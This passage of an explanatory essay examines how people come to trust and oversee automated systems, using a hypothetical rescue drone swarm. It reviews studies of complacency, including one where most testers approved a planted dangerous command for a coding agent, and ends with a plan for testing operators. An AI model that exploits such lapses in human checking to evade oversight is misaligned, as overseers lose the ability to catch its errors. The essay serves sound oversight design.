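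The rule of three applies only to flights like those already made. If 95 of a pilot's 100 clean flights were over open moorland and five were over woods, her record over woods rules out only failure rates above about 45%. (With so few flights, 3/n is too rough, so this figure comes from the exact equation.) Repeated flights over one calm hillside also provide less evidence than the same number in varied places and weather, because the swarm faces nearly the same conditions each time. A software update can make the whole record out of date.

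### Judging early, and without knowing the answers

People often judge a robot's reliability before they have enough evidence. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality. Every four seconds, the arm sorted an object into one of two bins, choosing the correct bin 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Students pressed a button once they felt they understood how reliable it was. The arm's accuracy then changed or stayed the same, and students pressed again when they noticed a change and once more when they were confident of the new level. They made these judgements before they had seen enough to be justifiably confident.

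An observer needs to see about 46 objects sorted, which takes three minutes, to estimate an accuracy of 75% to within 12.5 points either way with 95% confidence. The students had reasons to hurry. Their session lasted about one hour, but they faced 37 trials with up to two such judgements in each, which would have taken nearly four hours at three minutes per judgement. Answering too soon also had no bad consequences for them.

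The students could at least see which bin each object went into, but a rescue pilot may never learn whether an all-clear was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this kind of feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

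The table shows how often participants adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation. The first two rows cover a question they had been unsure of. The last two cover the question they had answered correctly and with the most confidence, so the chatbot's answer was wrong.

| Fifth question | Told the right answers? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
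| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people relied about as much on a chatbot that had always been wrong as on one that had always been right (the difference in the last row is not statistically significant). Experience alone had not taught them which one to rely on. Similarly, if no one confirms the results of most of a pilot's searches, her trust after using the system could be hardly better informed than it was before.

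Jones and colleagues also gave some participants a one-line hint instead of a conversation. People followed hints less overall, but again a good or bad record made a clear difference only when they received feedback. So a chatbot's ability to persuade people, which a drone swarm lacks, doesn't explain the result. A more important difference is that the participants had only five short encounters and earned nothing for being right, while a drone pilot has months to notice indirect signs of trouble, such as drones that drift apart over trees.

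### Trust ratings and reliance after use

People may also keep following an adviser after learning that it is bad. In the experiment with feedback and unsure participants, 61% of those whose chatbot had been wrong four times still adopted its answer in the fifth conversation. They then rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Participants had little idea of the answer to the fifth question, and the researchers calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants also gave their rating after that conversation, when they had learned whether the chatbot's last answer was right. And a wrong answer in the experiment had no consequences for them, while the rating concerned real life. When people were confident of their own answer, only 21% switched. So they may have followed a poor chatbot largely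 because they had no better information, much as a rescue officer with nobody to send to check may accept an all-clear she doubts.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the link between trust and reliance directly. They gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's stated certainty and two pieces of evidence that participants could open. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Those who reported more trust at the end tended to have used more of the verdicts (a correlation of 0.425). Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance.

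The true correlation between trust and reliance may be even weaker. The paper also reports the correlation within each of the study's three groups, and all three figures are negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups did not differ significantly in trust or reliance, so these figures and the overall one cannot both be right. If the minus signs are misprints, the correlation within groups still averages only about 0.3. It is also unclear whether trust led to reliance, because people who had used many verdicts may have reported more trust to match.

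Participants in this study used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts but only 36% of its wrong ones, probably because they could check each verdict against the evidence. However, people who trusted the AI more based fewer of their decisions on that evidence (a correlation of −0.29), so they were less likely to notice its mistakes.

People can rely heavily on a system they don't trust much. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students told interviewers that they had little confidence in AI's competence but relied on it heavily. They thought more highly of human experts but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. A new pilot may similarly ask the swarm's software about a strange reading to avoid asking her team leader.

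Even if people's reliance on a machine matched their trust in it perfectly, they could still rely on it at the wrong times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people accepted an AI's correct advice and rejected its wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings cannot show this. A count of how often people follow the machine cannot show it either. Suppose a swarm gives 100 all-clears, of which 95 are correct, and two pilots each accept 95 of them. If one pilot rejects the five wrong ones, she is right every time. If the other rejects five correct ones and accepts all five wrong ones, she is right only 90 times and leaves five people on the hill. Both have relied on the swarm equally often, and both may give it a trust rating of 6. Only two of the 22 studies tested people with relevant expertise, so it is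 unclear how well professionals tell correct advice from wrong advice.

### Complacency and the first failure

People who distrust a machine may not see it work, but people can also trust a machine so much that they miss its mistakes. They are complacent if they check it less than they should because it has been working well. Furuya and colleagues cite research in which people who monitored automation poorly also thought it more reliable, perhaps because they missed its mistakes. Suppose a swarm wrongly clears 5% of the woods it searches. A pilot who sends people to search every wood again will find five mistakes in 100 woods. If she rechecks only one wood in ten and assumes the other results were right, she will find about one mistake in 200 woods, and the swarm will seem to make a tenth as many mistakes as it does.

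Operators sometimes check a system less for good reasons rather than out of complacency. A team with six tired volunteers can't search every wood twice, and the system's good record is a sound reason to send them elsewhere. But the record becomes less informative as checks become rarer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when an AI agent that writes and runs computer code asks users to approve its actions, they approve 97% of the requests. Most of the actions are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each person's session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

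This result is consistent with complacency, but the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most human approvals with its own automatic check.

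The first failure after a long run of successes causes a large drop in trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes an experiment by Lee and Moray with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which trust rose gently until a pump failed on the 26th trial, then fell sharply. Manzey and colleagues found a similar drop when automation failed after a series of successes. Guo and Yang's formula produces the same pattern. With the weights used above, a 25th consecutive success raises the pilot's trust by 0.002, but a failure on the next flight lowers it by 0.085.

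That fall in trust comes too late to help with the failure that caused it. People can catch that failure if they are still checking, and two of the earlier experiments suggest that whether they keep checking depends on the task. Nearly all of Nkusi and colleagues' drivers still avoided the construction barrier, but more than half of Ullrich and colleagues' cat owners did not find out in time that the feeding robot had failed. The drivers could see the barrier through the windscreen, whereas the cat owners had to give up a day's trip to check. A false all-clear from a swarm is more like the robot's failure, because somebody has to go and look to discover the error.

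### How users of an AI agent change their habits

Most experiments last a few hours, but software companies can record how people use a system over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such records for the same coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

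Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions to mean that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This change would be sensible if they have learned which mistakes to look for. It also means that neither figure alone is a good measure of trust, because more automatic approval suggests more trust and more interruptions might suggest less.

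There are several other explanations. The agent asks for approval by default, so some people may have wanted to let it run from the start but been slow to change the setting. Experienced users may give it harder tasks, which need more correction. They may also have learned which tasks it does well and hand over only those, in which case they would approve more without trusting it more on a given task. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so sessions by very experienced users tend to be the most recent, when the agent may have been better.

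People who stop using an agent can also change the averages, as they can in surveys of regular taxi passengers. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically, 80 do not, and nobody ever changes their habits. If 16 of the 20 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, but only 24 of the 80 are, then 16 of the remaining 40 users approve everything. The share has doubled from 20% to 40%, although no one has come to trust the agent more. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th. If they also asked new users how often they expected to let the agent run by itself later on, they could compare those forecasts directly with what the users went on to do.

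It is even harder to judge calibration from the records, because they do not show which interruptions were needed or which mistakes users missed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had received enough help to continue alone.

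## Designing and assessing human oversight

A rescue service that plans to buy a drone swarm may ask its officers how far they would trust one. It may then use their answers to decide what information to display, how many officers to put on a shift, when the swarm should hand over control and what training to require, and to judge whether the officers will catch the swarm's mistakes. Opinions from people who have never used a swarm are good enough for parts of some of these decisions but useless for others.

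### What opinions before use can decide

Officers' opinions are most useful for choosing which information to display. They know what a search requires, and Davis and Venkatesh found that people could judge a program's usefulness from a description about as well as after using it. If officers ask to see every drone's battery level, a designer can rely on that request. But they can't say in advance how much information they could take in during a search, and Ahlskog and colleagues' rescue professionals missed some of what was on their screens. To find out, the service could have officers fly the same simulated search with different displays, and count the faults they notice. It should not choose a display by trust ratings alone, because officers might give the highest ratings to one that hid the swarm's failures.

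Opinions are a poor basis for staffing, because a wrong forecast of how often officers intervene could double or halve the number of staff the service needs. Suppose each drone can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of an officer's attention. In theory, one officer can look after (9 + 1) / 1 = 10 drones. If she is uneasy and checks each drone after four minutes instead, she can look after only five. The practical limit is lower in both cases because two drones will sometimes need her at once. The service should vary the number of drones per officer in a simulator and record delays and missed faults. The tests should include a very bad hour, since a shift planned around the average hour will be too small for an emergency.

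Before they have used a swarm, officers can already say which decisions they would insist on making themselves. The Swedish firefighters who planned with an imaginary swarm, for example, reserved the final all-clear for crews on the ground. This choice is partly about who should bear responsibility, and officers can make it without predicting how much they will trust the swarm. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, also take account of the time available. They suggest that a person should approve each action when there are long gaps between decisions, as in planning a route, and should only supervise when human decisions may be too slow. Officers need timed, unannounced handovers to find out how quickly they would grasp the situation if the swarm handed them control after a quiet hour, because they can't know this beforehand.

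The same issue arises when a machine takes control from a person. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system acts only after the point where a pilot would normally have pulled up, so it seldom interferes with the mission. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots, according to Hobbs and Li. They also cite a study in which one pilot thought a single mistake by the system would probably make pilots turn it off. That pilot was predicting other people's reliance, and the Air Force could check the prediction by recording how many pilots switch the system off after it intervenes for no reason.

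Officers can name some of the gaps in their knowledge that training should cover, such as never having lost contact with eight drones at once. They won't ask for practice with a fault they have never heard of, so the service also needs the developer's list of known failures. To test whether a course works, the service could train a random half of the officers, then compare how many faults each half catches in a simulator before training the rest. A second test after a month without flying would show how much the trained officers had forgotten.

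Opinions can't establish that oversight is effective, because people can't report mistakes they didn't notice. Even after a year with the swarm, an officer's opinion leaves out those mistakes, which matter most.

### One check in five or one in twenty

Suppose a swarm makes 1,000 decisions about whether patches of ground are clear, and 2% of them are wrong. Officers said in interviews that they would check one decision in five, and the service's oversight plan assumes that they do. After months of use, they check one in twenty. If the checks fall at random and always reveal an error, then

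errors caught = decisions × error rate × share checked

| | In the plan | After months of use |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked | 200 | 50 |
| Errors caught, on average | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Errors missed, on average | 16 | 19 |
| Chance of catching none | 1% | 36% |

The forecast was that the officers would catch four errors, but they catch one, and 19 now get through. The wrong forecast accounts for only three of those. The plan was weak to begin with and would have missed the other 16 even if everyone had followed it.

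Asking the officers whether they trust the swarm would not have revealed any of this. They might have rated their trust at 6 out of 7 both in the interviews and months later. They might also correctly say that the swarm is right 98% of the time, so their trust would be well calibrated while they caught one error in 20. The drop in checking doesn't prove that their trust has risen either, since they may have fewer volunteers to send. If the service asks officers what share of decisions they will check, it can compare their answers with its logs.

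Whether checking one decision in twenty is enough depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm an error does. Random checks find one error for every 50 decisions checked. If each check takes two volunteers an hour, finding one error takes 100 hours of volunteers' time. That may be worth it when the error is a missed walker in January, but few teams could keep it up. They could find more errors with the same number of checks by choosing which decisions to check. If the swarm marks 100 of its decisions as uncertain, and those 100 contain 12 of the 20 errors, then 50 checks spread at random among them would catch six errors on average instead of one. The service would first need evidence that the marked decisions contain more errors than the others.

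People who check a wrong decision do not always notice that it is wrong, so the formula also needs the chance that they do. In Anthropic's test of approvals for its coding agent, a person had to approve each request, yet only 13.6% of people refused the planted dangerous command. If officers had to approve all 1,000 of the swarm's decisions and noticed errors at that rate, they would catch about 2.7 of the 20 errors, fewer than the four they would catch by checking one decision in five properly. Approving computer commands is a different job from searching a hillside, so that rate may not apply to the officers. Still, requiring a person to approve every decision does not guarantee that people catch more errors.

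### Reliance in the right places

Officers usually decide which of the swarm's judgements to overrule, and some choose better than others. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure how well people make such choices. Each person records her own judgement, then sees the machine's and makes a final decision. Her reliance is the share of disagreements in which she goes with the machine. Cases where the two agree don't count, because there is no way to tell whom she followed. She over-relies if her share is higher than that of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

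In an invented example, an officer and a swarm disagree 100 times about whether a patch of ground is clear, so one of them is right each time. Sixty of the disagreements concern open ground, where the swarm is right 54 times. The other 40 concern woodland, where the swarm is right 10 times. The officer follows the swarm in 50 of the open-ground cases and 30 of the woodland cases. Within each kind of ground, she chooses no better than chance.

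| What she could do | Times she follows the swarm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow it | 100 | 64 |
| Follow it only over open ground | 60 | 84 |
| Follow it 80 times, in the best places | 80 | 74 |
| What she does | 80 | 61 |

She makes 23 fewer correct decisions than she could have. Ten of these come from following the swarm too often (84 − 74), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 13 come from following it in the wrong cases (74 − 61), which they call discrimination loss. She would have done slightly better by always following the swarm, so her oversight makes the results worse.

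The two losses may need different remedies. An officer who misjudges how often the swarm is right may only need to see its test results. An officer who knows its overall accuracy but doesn't use what she can see in each case may need a clearer display or a stronger reason to look carefully. When Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments, they found sources of loss that the original researchers had not identified. The method can also give more weight to a missed walker than to a wasted search. But it requires knowing the right answers, which is much easier in a simulator or an exercise than on a real callout.

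### What official rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain listed uses and safety components of products that other EU laws regulate. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires designers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

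These requirements mostly concern design, and Article 14 does not prescribe a test of whether trained overseers catch errors. Arguably, a developer can't know whether people can oversee a system "effectively" without watching them try, but a company could also read the article as a list of features to build. The article sets a staffing number only for systems that identify people from their biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

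Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation could meet that duty with certificates and job descriptions, without measuring how its staff perform. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an officer who knows about automation bias may still accept a false all-clear because she is tired and has nobody to send.

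None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. It provides for guidelines on applying Article 14, and these guidelines could still call for tests with trained users.

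These rules may apply to a rescue swarm only indirectly. When the EU adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account, including Article 14. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the Act does not cover swarms used only for military purposes.

The main text for US weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its operators intended, it must break off or ask them for further input. The directive also requires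 training, and realistic tests during development and under operational conditions.

The directive's operational tests bring it closer than Article 14 to requiring evidence from use. US law defines operational testing as a field trial of whether equipment suits typical military users, so such users should take part. The directive also requires the armed services to test any later changes to a weapon and watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. But its general policy is mainly about whether the weapon works as intended. It sets no minimum for how many of the weapon's errors operators must catch, and it does not require anyone to compare what operators expected to do with what they did. It also exempts unarmed vehicles, so it would not cover a swarm that only searches.

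These requirements come from the January 2023 version, which may since have been replaced. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that officials had 90 days to complete it. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that compressed testing or reduced operators' ability to use their judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to share details of its safety tests with Congress.

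The British equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice the ministry's five ethical principles for AI. The principle of understanding requires that the relevant people understand a system and its outputs, and that the design helps them do this. The principle of reliability requires regular tests of whether the system performs as expected. Neither principle by itself requires the ministry to measure whether trained operators catch a system's mistakes, although a project's testing plan could include this.

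### A staged assessment

A service could collect the missing evidence by following the same officers from before they see the swarm until months after they start using it. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a similar progression for spacecraft software, which they test first in a simple simulation, then in a more detailed one, then on the real processor and hardware, and finally in orbit. The software must meet set criteria before moving to the next stage. Their framework does not test operators, but a service could also require the people who oversee a swarm to meet criteria at each stage.

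1. **Forecasts.** Before any briefing, each officer writes down the trust rating she expects to give after six months, the share of all-clears she expects to check, and the share of errors she expects to catch. She makes separate forecasts for a good swarm and a poor one, and can say that she has no basis to judge. The service puts the answers away so that nobody tries to live up to them.
2. **Briefing.** Officers learn how often the swarm succeeded in tests on each kind of ground, then answer the same questions again. Comparing the two sets of answers shows what the description changed.
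3. **Simulation.** Officers run searches in which the service knows the right answers. It records what they check, what they overrule and what they miss, as well as their trust ratings.
4. **Supervised use.** Officers fly the real swarm in exercises, beside an instructor who can take over.
5. **Extended use.** The service keeps recording for six months of ordinary work, then asks for a last rating and compares everything with the first forecasts.
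6. **Updates.** After a significant software update, officers return to the simulator before they use the new version on a callout.

The swarm may make too few natural errors to show whether officers catch them, so the service has to plant some. In an exercise, it could hide a heated dummy in a wood and make the swarm report that the wood is clear. Five planted errors would be too few, because officers who catch 20% of errors would miss all five about one time in three (0.8^5). If officers caught at most one of 30, the service could be fairly sure that their true rate was below 20%, because officers with a 20% rate would do that badly only about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so the service should spread them across many officers and searches.

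Planted errors can also distort the trust they are meant to test. Adding 30 of them to 1,000 decisions would raise the swarm's error rate from 2% to about 5%, and officers would rightly check more. Adding 30 to 10,000 decisions would raise the rate only to about 2.3%. The service should tell officers from the start that it plants errors, but not when, and should tell them afterwards which errors were planted so that those don't lower their trust in the swarm.

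The following invented results show why the last stage matters. Each row gives the officers' average.

| | Trust out of 7 | All-clears checked | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast, for month six | 5.2 | 20% | 6 of 30 |
| In simulation | 5.0 | 30% | 9 of 30 |
| In supervised use | 5.3 | 20% | 6 of 30 |
| In month six | 5.4 | 5% | 1 of 30 |

A service that stopped assessing its officers after supervised use would conclude that they had predicted both their trust and their behaviour very well. By month six, their trust is still within 0.2 points of the forecast, but they check a quarter as much as they expected. They may check more when an instructor is beside them than when they work alone. The service should also compare each officer's forecast with her own results.

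To judge whether the officers rely on the swarm too much, the service must compare their reliance with how reliable the swarm is, separately for open ground, woodland and any other conditions that affect its reliability. When failures are rare, the officers' own flights can't establish that reliability, as the rule of three shows. In the extreme case of civil aviation, Hobbs and Li give the requirement for aircraft electronics as about one catastrophic fault in a billion, which nobody could confirm by watching aircraft fly. The service therefore needs the developer's test results. It should also recheck a random sample of the all-clears that officers accepted, which would reveal some of the errors they missed.

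The test after an update can be shorter. Suppose a new version finds more people under trees but misses more people in snow. Officers who learned last winter that they could rely on the swarm over snow would now overtrust it there. A simulated search over snow could reveal this in an afternoon, if the developer has tested the new version well enough to know where it got worse. The test should also include some conditions where performance hasn't changed, because officers who hear that the software is better may start checking less everywhere.

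### Cost, danger and machines that do not exist yet

The questionnaires would take a small rescue team little time. If 12 officers each spend ten minutes on one at four stages, the total is eight hours. Simulators, dummies and rechecks cost much more, but a developer has to test the swarm in simulations and field trials anyway, and officers could take part in those. Several teams with the same swarm could also pool their results, which would give them enough officers to learn something. A team that still can't afford the full assessment should at least record its officers' forecasts and log what they check. It would then know whether they check one decision in five, but not how many errors they miss.

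Planted errors can be dangerous, so they belong in simulations and exercises, with a second crew that knows where the dummy casualty is. Nobody should make a swarm ignore a real casualty to see whether an officer notices. Safety software can reduce the remaining risk. Hobbs and colleagues use one program to watch for signs that the spacecraft's AI is performing badly and another to override commands that would break strict safety limits. They also note that early experiments in space mostly let AI control only which way a spacecraft points, because mistakes in pointing are more manageable than mistakes in where it goes. A rescue service could similarly let the swarm search ground that a crew will search again anyway. However, people behave differently when they know that nothing serious can go wrong, as the robot evacuation experiments suggest. On real callouts, the service would have to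 learn from natural errors by rechecking some of the ground the swarm had cleared.

It is harder to answer a designer who needs a decision now about a swarm that nobody has built. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar "trust gap", in which people don't trust a system because it has had too little testing, and won't let it be tested more because they don't trust it. Simulating the swarm can partly get around this. A hidden person can stand in for software that doesn't exist yet, as one did with the robot that led people through smoke. Designers can also run the simulation at several levels of reliability, since they don't yet know which one they will achieve. If officers miss most errors both when the swarm is right 90% of the time and when it is right 98% of the time, that finding probably doesn't depend on which version the designers build.

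Some decisions will still have to rest on opinion. The service can then write the opinion into its plan as an assumption with a number and a date. For example, the plan might assume that officers will check one in five all-clears, and commit the service to counting the checks three months after the swarm arrives. If the share checked has fallen below 15%, the service would add staff or change which decisions officers check.
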